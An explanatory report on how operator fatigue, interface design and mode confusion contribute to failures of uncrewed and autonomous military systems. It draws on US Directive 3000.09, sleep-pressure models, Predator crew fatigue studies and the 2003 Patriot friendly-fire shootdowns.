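# Operator fatigue and human-machine interaction failures in autonomous military systems

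## What can fail between an operator and an autonomous military system

An uncrewed system consists of a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, its control station, its radio or satellite link, and its operators. Armed forces use these systems in the air, on land and at sea for surveillance, transport, mine clearance and attack. Some respond to each command from a remote pilot. Others use their own software to follow a route or track an object, and a few can choose what to attack. Under US policy, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on.

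An operator is a person who controls or supervises an uncrewed vehicle or weapon. Most systems need several people. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew of one small strike drone in Ukraine at three to six people: the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Crews who work remotely from a desk or a dugout still get tired.

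Fatigue here means a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, long wakefulness, the time of day or prolonged work. It is broader than sleepiness. A well-rested person may be fatigued in the sixth hour of watching an empty road, as may someone who slept badly and has just started work.

### The control loop

For example, an unarmed surveillance drone with a propeller and a camera might circle above a road for most of a day while its crew works in a control station several hundred kilometres away. Control runs in a loop of five steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

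The loop starts with a decision by the operator, such as having the drone follow a truck that turns off the road. The operator bases this decision on what they see on the screen and what they believe about fuel, weather and the height of the ground ahead. They may overlook the truck, misjudge the fuel or pick a path that runs too close to a ridge. Fatigue affects this step first, although it also affects how well the operator carries out the next one.

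The operator then enters the decision at the control station, for example by clicking a new point on a map and typing in a height. The station's software encodes both as a digital command, normally encrypted, with a check code that allows the aircraft to reject a garbled copy. A human-machine interaction failure is a failure in this exchange between operator and machine, such as a misread display, a wrong belief about the system's mode or a command with an unintended effect. The operator might type a height in feet into a field set to metres, or send a new route while the autopilot is in a mode that doesn't accept them. The station's computer can also freeze or crash regardless of what the operator does.

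A control link carries the operator's commands to the aircraft. At short range this is a direct radio signal; beyond the horizon it usually passes through a satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command and its reply spend roughly half a second in transit, excluding processing time. Hills, distance, storms, jamming or a faulty antenna can weaken the signal or cut it. A lost link is an interruption long enough for the vehicle to start its pre-programmed response, which for a surveillance drone might be to climb, circle and then fly home. A shorter dropout only delays a command or spoils a few seconds of video. According to CSIS, most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link. That description fits cheap battlefield drones better than large surveillance aircraft, which carry instructions for responding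 to a lost link.

The drone's flight computer checks the command, works out how to reach the new point, and moves the control surfaces and throttle. At this step, an engine can fail, an actuator can jam, ice can change how the wing behaves, or a programming mistake can surface months after delivery. Software can also cause trouble when it works as designed. If a storm forms across the route home that the crew stored before take-off, a drone that loses its link will fly into the storm.

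The drone's camera sends the operator video, and other instruments send position, airspeed, engine temperature and the state of the autopilot. Cloud may hide the road, a blocked probe may give a wrong airspeed, and an enemy may broadcast false navigation signals. Since this data travels over the same link as the commands, an interruption can leave old data on the screen. If the display does not mark it as old, the operator may steer based on a position the drone has already left.

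The operator bases each new command on the system's last report, so a fault can surface several steps away from its origin. If a probe malfunctions and gives a false airspeed, the figure looks the same on a screen as a true one, and an operator who reacts sensibly to it may put the aircraft in danger. An investigator who examines only the last command will find human error and miss the malfunction.

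### Three levels of autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by whether a human or the system selects the target. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it covers a remotely flown drone armed with a missile but not an unarmed surveillance drone, even though their control loops are much the same.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch, also belong to this category. The crew must fire some of these missiles at a time and place that make the seeker likely to find only what the operator selected when it switches on. The operator still decides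 what to hit, often based on what the software has shown them.

That decision can go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, but a general class such as a model of tank does not. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for the scattered vehicles one by one. An operator with a working link and a clear picture could decide again, but without them the swarm has to rely on the earlier selection.

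An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement. The Department of Defense requires that operators be able to do so before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon itself has failed. Strictly, such a system is a type of autonomous weapon, not a halfway stage. The operator monitors the system instead of choosing targets, and must notice that something is wrong, understand it and send a stop command in time. This requires an alert operator, an accurate display and a working two-way link. If the operator has dozed off or the link has dropped, nobody can stop the weapon, even though it still counts as operator-supervised under the definition.

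At the third level, no one needs to supervise the engagement. Just Security says the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters, is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A more recent candidate is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a weapon that can search an area before diving onto a target), which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025. It is uncertain how far the V2U can operate without a human. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has only come closest.

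Even here people have plenty to do, most of it before launch. They decide whether the weapon suits the mission, set the area and the time limit, load the data, check the forecast, service the equipment and activate the weapon. If a tired planner enters the wrong boundary, no supervisor will be watching for the error later. Under US policy, those who authorise or direct the use of such a weapon have the same duty of care as those who operate it.

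Academic writers describe the same range in different terms. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous level, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Neither set of terms describes a fixed property of the hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 says a human operator conducts its strikes, but after a United Nations report on the drone's use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked without a data connection to an operator. Some weapons have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and their operators must know which is active. If they are mistaken, the weapon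 could pick a target while they wait for it to request approval.

### How the directive defines failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the inability of a system to perform as intended or designed. Because the definition includes perceived loss, a crew's mistaken belief that its weapon has stopped responding counts as a failure even if every component works.

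A list of possible causes follows, with separate entries for human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions and communications degradation. It also includes software coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list is open-ended and does not name fatigue or weather. Fatigue would have to count as a source of human error, and a storm as a source of malfunction, degraded communications or an unanticipated situation.

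The items overlap, and the directive gives no rule for separating them. Jamming is one way to degrade communications, yet the two have separate entries. When an operator presses the wrong one of two identical buttons, human error and poor interface design both contribute, so two careful analysts could file the event under different headings.

The definition also does not cover how causes combine. A single storm, for example, can weaken the link, prolong the shift and hide the ground from the camera on the same night. When one failure makes another more likely, analysts call this dependence, and they cannot simply multiply the separate probabilities. A list of separate causes is a reasonable checklist for designers, but it does not show whether two safeguards that look independent will fail together.

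This gap bears on the directive's goal of reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Most failures do not lead to an unintended engagement. For example, an armed drone that loses its engine and crashes in an empty field has not engaged anything. For failures that could lead to one, the directive's standard is an "acceptable" level of risk that still allows the mission to succeed, and it expressly rejects minimizing risk by never firing. Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires an estimate, which will be too low if it treats linked causes as separate.

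The directive is more specific about the interface. It must be readily understandable to trained operators, should make clear which actions fall to them and which to the system, and must give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its operator intended must break off or obtain further input. This rule is relevant when a communications link is cut, although it does not mention that case. The military services must also certify that operators have had suitable training. The directive does not limit how long those operators may work or specify how much sleep they need beforehand.

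### Where the directive stands

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The current list of causes uses the phrase "faulty human-machine interaction" instead of "human-machine interaction failures", which appeared in the original list quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when the directive came out. Nothing suggests that the new phrase was meant to change the policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 revision, said it consisted of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", as Breaking Defense reported, and attributed its timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years.

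A larger revision may be on the way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, no news report had described a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publicity. The 2023 definition of failure remains the latest one publicly available.

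The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control, meaning systems they can monitor and correct. These aims may conflict if faster adoption means less testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised this concern in a letter a week after the memorandum, asking what would protect US and allied forces if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

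Outside experts have argued mainly about what the directive should cover. CSIS would expand the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that assigns targets across a whole force, while Just Security would tighten the existing categories, starting with the specific target group. Neither addresses the definition of failure.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft deals more directly with operator control. It would require that operators can supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data, end its operation and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves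 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful for studying how causes combine, because they include cases where a tired operator and a failing link coincided but nothing was hit.

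## How fatigue degrades the people who supervise uncrewed systems

Operators of uncrewed systems get tired mainly because they lose sleep, work at hours when their body clock promotes sleep, have too much to do for too long, or watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Each cause can slow reactions and weaken attention, but a remedy for one may do little for another. Researchers have measured reaction time and attention far more often than judgement, so they know less about whether tired crews make worse decisions.

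### Where fatigue comes from

Sleep loss slows people's reactions on average and causes lapses, moments when a person responds very late or not at all. The standard measure of both is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person spends three to ten minutes pressing a button whenever a signal appears at unpredictable intervals. Researchers usually count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. *Sleep, time, and space* (Maki, Fink and Weaver, 2022) reviewed 28 studies of airline pilots, truck drivers and astronauts. Shorter sleep, shorter time off duty and early starts were associated with slower reactions, more lapses and more premature presses. None of this evidence comes from drone crews, although the underlying biology is the same.

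The body clock lowers alertness in the hours before dawn, even in people who have slept, and makes daytime sleep short and broken, so night workers often suffer from both problems. Early shifts also shorten sleep. In one study reviewed by Maki and colleagues, 44 airline pilots slept 5.7 hours before an early take-off and 6.8 hours before later ones.

Overload causes what psychologists call active fatigue, which comes from prolonged, demanding control. An operator might be steering around a storm by hand while answering radio calls and dealing with a fuel warning. People in this position usually drop tasks, starting with whatever seems least urgent. They may still react quickly on the main task for a while, but they stop checking other things, so they base their decisions on older and less complete information.

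Passive fatigue occurs when the machine does most of the work and the person has little to do except watch. It produces boredom, drowsiness and a gradual withdrawal of effort. The best-known result is the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare signals as monitoring goes on. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier experiments, puts its onset as early as 20 to 35 minutes into a task. In one experiment, responses began to drop after two or three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of the initial rate. The review also links the strain of prolonged watching to more decision errors.

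Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines during a task. Some think sustained attention is hard work that drains a limited mental resource, so easier displays should help. Others think people disengage because the task is dull and leaves them no control, so making it easier could worsen the decline. Some also doubt that the laboratory effect carries over to real crews, who take breaks and switch between tasks.

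These sources of fatigue can add to one another. Thompson and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment with US Army drone operators who worked flights of either three hours or eight to ten hours. At night, the operators on the long flights became worse at detecting and recognising targets and reacted more slowly, while those on the short flights showed no such change.

### The two-process model of sleep

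The Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed the two-process model in 1982, and many later fatigue models build on it. The first process is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. During waking hours it follows

S(t) = 1 − (1 − S0) exp(−t/τ)

where S is sleep pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, S0 is its value on waking and t is the number of hours awake. The time constant τ sets how fast pressure builds. After τ hours awake, the remaining gap between S and its maximum of 1 has shrunk to about 37 per cent of its starting size. A common value for τ is 18.2 hours, which researchers derived from recordings of slow brain waves during sleep. Individuals differ.

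For an operator who wakes with S0 = 0.2, the exponential term after 8 hours awake is exp(−8/18.2), or about 0.64, so S = 1 − 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.48. After 18 hours, the exponential term is 0.37 and S is about 0.70. Sleep pressure rises more slowly as the day goes on, by about 0.28 in the first 8 hours and 0.22 in the next 10.

Sleep pressure falls faster during sleep than it builds during waking, with a time constant of about 4.2 hours. If the operator goes to bed with S at 0.70, eight hours of sleep lowers it to about 0.10, and four hours lowers it to about 0.27. Eight hours into the next working day, S will be 0.42 after the longer sleep and 0.53 after the shorter one.

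The second process is the body clock's daily rhythm. A simple way to include it is to add a wave that peaks before dawn and is lowest in the late afternoon. If the wave adds 0.10 at 5 a.m. and subtracts 0.10 at 5 p.m. (illustrative round numbers), an operator awake for 8 hours scores 0.38 at 5 p.m. but 0.58 at 5 a.m. An operator who got up at 11 a.m. the previous day and is still working at 5 a.m. scores 0.80.

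These figures measure sleep pressure, not error rates. A score of 0.70 does not mean that an operator will miss 70 per cent of targets, or that they are about one and a half times as likely to make a mistake as someone at 0.48. To predict performance from sleep pressure, analysts have to fit a further conversion to test results. In the basic model, one long night of sleep also clears almost all of the debt, whereas people who sleep too little for weeks tend to keep getting worse. The model has no term for workload or boredom, so it treats a night of frantic activity and a night of watching a field as equally tiring.

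### How military schedulers use these models

US military schedulers have used the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool, a desktop program based on a fatigue model called SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness). The scheduler enters crew members' planned work and sleep hours, and the program combines sleep history with time of day to plot predicted effectiveness as a percentage. A line at 77.5 per cent marks the level expected of someone the day after a night without sleep. If the curve for a shift falls below that line, the scheduler can move the shift, shorten it or plan a countermeasure such as a nap.

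In *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) used the program to compare four schedules for a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The squadron flew the Predator, an armed surveillance drone that the US Air Force has since retired. Every schedule had six days on and three days off, and each simulation covered 180 days.

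Permanent night work did as well as a rotation that changed shift once a month, but only when people kept their night-time hours on days off. It did worse when they went back to sleeping at night on days off, as did a rapid rotation of two day, two evening and two night shifts. In the squadron itself, about 40 per cent of crew members said they rarely or never kept the same sleep hours on days off as on workdays.

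Tvaryanas and colleagues also point out that SAFTE does not account for light exposure. Morning sun on the drive home strongly signals daytime to a night worker's body clock and stops it from shifting completely, so the program probably makes permanent night work look less fatiguing than it is.

Maki and colleagues describe a test that gives another reason for caution. Sixteen volunteers spent 45 days on a simulated space mission, with five hours in bed on weekdays and eight at weekends. Four fatigue models predicted the relative changes in reaction-test performance across days and sessions, but were less accurate at predicting performance after the five-hour nights. A commander with too few crews needs to plan for such short nights. The models are more trustworthy for ranking two rosters than for predicting how impaired a particular operator will be at a given hour.

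### OP-REPAIR: Predator crews before and after a shift

In April and May 2005, Thompson and colleagues tested Predator crews at Nellis who were remotely flying missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. The Air Force called the project OP-REPAIR. Thirty people volunteered and 28 finished: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators (who control the cameras) and 3 intelligence staff. Their missions could include firing weapons, and their unit had kept up a wartime pace for more than three years.

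Each shift lasted eight and a half hours, starting at 6:30 a.m., 2:30 p.m. or 10:30 p.m. Pilots and intelligence staff changed shift every one to two weeks, and sensor operators every 90 days. It is hard to judge the effect of fast rotation because almost everyone on the fast schedule was a pilot and everyone on the slow one was a sensor operator.

The participants took a ten-minute reaction test, an arithmetic test and mood questionnaires just before and after a shift. On a different day, the pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a Predator simulator before and after work. They had to descend, turn and speed up at the same time, each at a constant rate.

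| Measure | Change from start to end of shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | 7.1% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Lapses (over half a second) | No significant change |
| Correct arithmetic answers per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Airspeed error in simulator (pilots only) | About 185% larger |
| Altitude error in simulator (pilots only) | About 16% smaller, with wide variation |
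| Heading error in simulator (pilots only) | No significant change |

Reactions slowed by 10.9 per cent, which is less than 30 milliseconds for someone who normally reacts in a quarter of a second. That is much shorter than the half-second a command and its reply spend travelling through a satellite, and it would seldom determine whether a drone hits a hill. The slowing matters more as a sign that the operator's attention has weakened. The slowest reactions deteriorated most.

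The number of lapses did not rise significantly over a shift, and even the fastest responses became slower, which points to a general slowing as well. These results do not support Thompson and colleagues' explanation that more frequent lapses caused the slowing. The evening shift did finish with fewer lapses than the day and night shifts. Average reaction time worsened most on the night shift, as the two-process model would predict.

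The simulator results are harder to interpret because practice may have improved the pilots' flying between sessions and hidden some of the effects of fatigue. Thompson and colleagues suggest that airspeed control suffered because the Predator's display showed the rates of climb and turn but not how fast airspeed was changing, which pilots had to work out in their heads while doing everything else. If so, fatigue impaired performance most where the display helped least. The study tested only 12 pilots on one manoeuvre, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

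Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as moderately boring or worse. People who found the task more boring had slower reactions before and after the shift, but they did not slow down more during it. The correlation therefore does not show that a boring shift caused the decline, since tired people may find their work more boring.

Every pilot and sensor operator was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours. Yet 54 per cent of the participants met the survey's criteria for a possible sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7 per cent of a group from crewed aircraft. Participants who had flown more hours did not report more fatigue or perform worse on the reaction and arithmetic tests. A limit on flying hours does not control when people work or whether they can sleep between shifts.

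OP-REPAIR has the advantage of testing working crews, but it cannot separate the causes of their fatigue. By the end of a shift, participants had been awake longer, had spent hours at a screen and were at a different point in their circadian cycle. They could also drink coffee, and researchers could test them only when the mission allowed. The comparison groups came from other studies and did not include a matched group of Predator staff who worked ordinary days.

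### Surveys before and after a new schedule

*A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 people between October 2004 and May 2005. They were 31 Predator drone crew members, 54 crew members of the E-3 Sentry (a crewed radar aircraft), and 87 maintenance workers from the two units. The drone unit scored higher for fatigue than the E-3 unit on four of five questionnaires.

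Maintenance workers were as tired as crews, which suggests that remote flying was not the whole problem. Thompson and Tvaryanas suspected workload or staffing. They also found similar fatigue among people at home and people deployed abroad, but only six of the drone crew members were deployed, too few to usefully compare drone crews at home with those abroad.

The number of hours people said they slept, 6.6 on average, was unrelated to how tired they said they were. This is still consistent with the two-process model, which depends on when people sleep as well as how long. People are also poor at estimating their own sleep. A commander who only asks crews how long they slept could therefore overlook the most tired ones.

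The squadron then changed its schedule. Pilots had been working five days on, one off, five on and three off, with a new shift time each week. Under the new schedule, pilots and sensor operators worked six days on and three off, changing shifts once a month. Tvaryanas and colleagues expected fatigue to fall because crews would have longer to adjust their body clocks and more consecutive days to recover.

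In December 2006, 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators answered an online questionnaire, and their fatigue scores were essentially the same as those from 2005. They averaged 10.7 out of 24 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, which asks how likely a person is to doze off in eight everyday situations, such as reading or sitting in traffic. Nearly half scored above 10, which Tvaryanas and colleagues treated as a threshold for daytime sleepiness that could harm work and safety.

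In a survey of people operating an armed aircraft, about 41 per cent of respondents said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a very boring period. The answers are self-estimates to an added question that nobody had validated, so they do not show how often anyone fell asleep. They are still a reason for caution about any safeguard that relies on a watchful operator to stop a weapon.

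The two surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not track individuals between them. The new schedule may have had no effect, or a heavier workload may have cancelled out a benefit. Tvaryanas and colleagues blamed a crew shortage, which left too little time for recovery under any shift pattern.

### Monotony in a simulated drone mission

Field studies mix the effects of boredom and lost sleep. An experiment at the University of Central Florida came closer to isolating boredom by giving 131 psychology students a slow, two-hour mission with four simulated drones. Events arrived about twice a minute. The students' main jobs were to count green diamonds on a map image and to check whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. For each image the software recommended an answer, and the student had to accept or change it within 20 or 30 seconds.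 The software was right 87 per cent of the time for roughly half the group and 60 per cent of the time for the rest.

The students lost interest quickly, and their ratings of energy, motivation and alertness fell by 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop. Accuracy at counting diamonds held up fairly well in the second hour. On the harder tank task, students with the less reliable software were less accurate than at the start from about 45 to 105 minutes, then recovered in the last 15 minutes. Those with the more reliable software had a shorter dip, between 60 and 90 minutes.

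This decline began later than the usual 20 to 35 minutes, perhaps because the students switched between several tasks. Performance recovered late in the session, when the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes and seem to have tried harder. A purely physical exhaustion of attention would not lift so suddenly, so motivation probably explains part of the decline. It may not explain all of it, since performance fell more on the harder task.

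On the tank task, the students relied less on the software as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to save effort by relying on it more. They accepted its advice too readily at first, but by the end they accepted it less often than it was right. They may have stopped checking the software because doing so had become one more chore. After about 45 minutes, they also let more images expire without opening them.

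A supervisor who behaved like this could ignore a correct warning or fail to see it. It is uncertain how far real crews would do so. The participants were students with about an hour of training and nothing at stake. They saw only seven to nine images of each type in a quarter of an hour, so the accuracy figures fluctuate. Military operators are better trained, but their shifts are several times longer.

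### Thirty-four hours awake in a helicopter simulator

The US Army has recently tested severe sleep loss in pilots of crewed aircraft. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) kept helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours and gave them repeated laboratory tests and simulated flights. Eleven pilots took part and ten finished. The two-process model, with the values used earlier, gives a sleep pressure of about 0.88 after 34 hours awake.

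Reaction times and lapses both increased, although lapses had not increased significantly over a shift in OP-REPAIR. Pilots also responded more slowly and less accurately on a test of sustained attention to streams of digits. A short test in which they named the colour of printed words showed no significant effect, but accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout, so the test may have been too easy. Someone can do well on a brief, simple check and still be unfit for a long watch.

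The effect of time awake on the pilots' flying varied with how demanding the flight was. They strayed further from the required airspeed after 32 to 33 hours awake than after 8 to 9 hours on flights designed to be easy, but did better in the later session on flights designed to be demanding. Researchers saw some pilots nodding off in the later session and suggested that low engagement explained the poor results on the easy flight. That would fit the idea that a busy task can temporarily hide sleepiness that would show during a quiet one.

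However, the routes differed between sessions, and nobody had checked beforehand that they were equally difficult. Practice could also have helped. A research pilot graded extra cockpit tasks, such as fuel calculations, as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. These tasks came closest to testing judgement, but the results showed no clear trend. Failures were more common at 8 to 9 hours and at 32 to 33 hours than in the first flight, but not at 24 to 25 hours. Sleep loss alone should not have made failures rise so early and then fall.

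Kelley and colleagues also recorded heart activity, brain waves and eye movements. Pupil size changed with fatigue in all five tasks they analysed, generally shrinking as the pilots tired. Measuring it might eventually help a control station detect a sleepy operator, although bright screens also shrink the pupils.

The results support a general link between sleep loss and weaker attention, but they do not show how large the effect is in drone crews. The pilots tested stayed awake through a night and the following day, whereas a Predator crew could hand over after a normal shift. The pilots also sat in a moving simulator, which gave them physical cues that a remote operator lacks.

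### Crews in Ukraine

Unlike the crews at Nellis, many drone crews in Ukraine work close to the front and can come under attack. Recent evidence about their experience comes from interviews, which do not measure alertness. *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) is based on in-depth interviews with Ukrainian veterans who had operated drones. It deals mainly with their health, relationships and identity after service.

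One 39-year-old veteran rejected the comparison with a computer game. He said that flying from his position over familiar houses and rivers "felt as though you no longer had legs, but wings." His account describes deep absorption, unlike the boredom of the Predator crews. It is one person's memory and does not record how quickly he reacted or how much he had slept.

Skorokhod and colleagues warn that findings from foreign drone crews may not apply to Ukraine, because those crews worked in safety and used different aircraft in different ways. Their warning is about mental health, but it applies to fatigue too. A crew that flies short attack missions from a dugout may suffer less from monotony and more from broken sleep, danger and overload, while one that watches a quiet stretch of the front all night may have more in common with the crew in Nevada. Reaction tests and sleep recordings taken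 before and after shifts at the front could show how large the difference is.

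## How interfaces and automation lead operators into error

An interface can mislead an operator who is rested, trained and paying attention, and a tired operator is less likely to notice in time. Operators may misjudge which mode their system is in, accept its recommendations too readily, take over from a colleague without all the information they need, or miss what an alarm means. Investigators can often reconstruct such errors from recorded data and interviews, but they have more difficulty establishing how much fatigue contributed because they rarely have measurements of the crew's alertness.

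### Confusion about the system's mode

A mode is a setting that changes how a system behaves, including how it responds to a given command. Mode confusion occurs when an operator gives a command that suits the mode they believe is active but not the mode the system is in.

In 2018 a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, landed too far along the runway during a test at West Wales Airport, and its computer did not register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the software began an automatic go-around, powering the aircraft up to climb away and try again. Forces News reported that the pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground, and it glided over a road and into a tree. Investigators concluded that the drone would have completed the go-around if the crew had not intervened.

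Cutting the engine is sensible when an aircraft is about to roll off the end of a runway, but wrong when it has just begun to climb. The pilot probably acted as if the aircraft was still about to run off the runway, a few seconds after the software had moved on to the climb.

Fatigue should make mode errors more likely. Unless the display shows the mode prominently, the operator has to remember the last change, and tired people tend to stop checking anything outside their main task. This is an inference, since the studies of Predator crews and helicopter pilots did not test whether people knew which mode they were in.

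### Over-reliance on the system's advice

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. The operator sees a label or recommendation, believes it because the system is usually right, and acts on it without making an available check. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) links it to poor monitoring and to a habit of doing whatever the machine recommends. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) Beyond air defence, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that officers using automated nuclear early-warning systems could surrender their judgement in the same way during a crisis.

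Fatigue does not necessarily strengthen this bias. In the University of Central Florida experiment, tired students relied on the software less and ignored more of its images.

For weapons, the effect of that kind of withdrawal depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. A semi-automatic weapon will not fire without approval, so an inattentive operator may miss a real attack. An automatic weapon fires unless somebody stops it, so an inattentive operator lets it fire, just as one who trusted it blindly would.

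### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can engage targets automatically or have an operator work through each engagement by hand. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and a radar track is easier to misread. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recalls that the Army originally told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for manual engagement.

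During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Programmers had made these criteria broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, although the Patriot crew faced only Iraq's. A symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

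One of the battery crew's two main ways to check this was identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They sent the query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and certain power failures would not have shown up in the cockpit. The battery could interrogate the encrypted Mode 4 but did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure on the aircraft might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

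The other check was the wider air picture. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio relay. The Board thought that a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF, and that the lack of a direct link might explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. If so, the missing equipment weakened two safeguards that would look independent on a checklist.

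The crew had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, three minutes passed between the jet's classification and its destruction, including the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than false alarms. They fired, which the rules of engagement allowed.

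*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command called the shootdown "perceived self-defense" and that its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry's longer list of causes is more useful for prevention. A broken transponder should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down, and it was enough here only because the other protections were also weak.

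The training made more sense for a war with heavy missile attacks than for this one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Suppose the software mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would give about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. An operator who knows only that the software correctly identifies 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly flights would have no reason to expect so many false warnings.

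Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that operators' training did not cover this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

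After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Batteries left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this precaution helped cause the second shootdown. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

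This was mode confusion in a weapon system, since the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A Central Command summary, in a news story kept by the AI Incident Database, also describes people acting on a missile that did not exist, but it differs on the track. In that version, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the headquarters then labelled the jet's flight path as a missile track.

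An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

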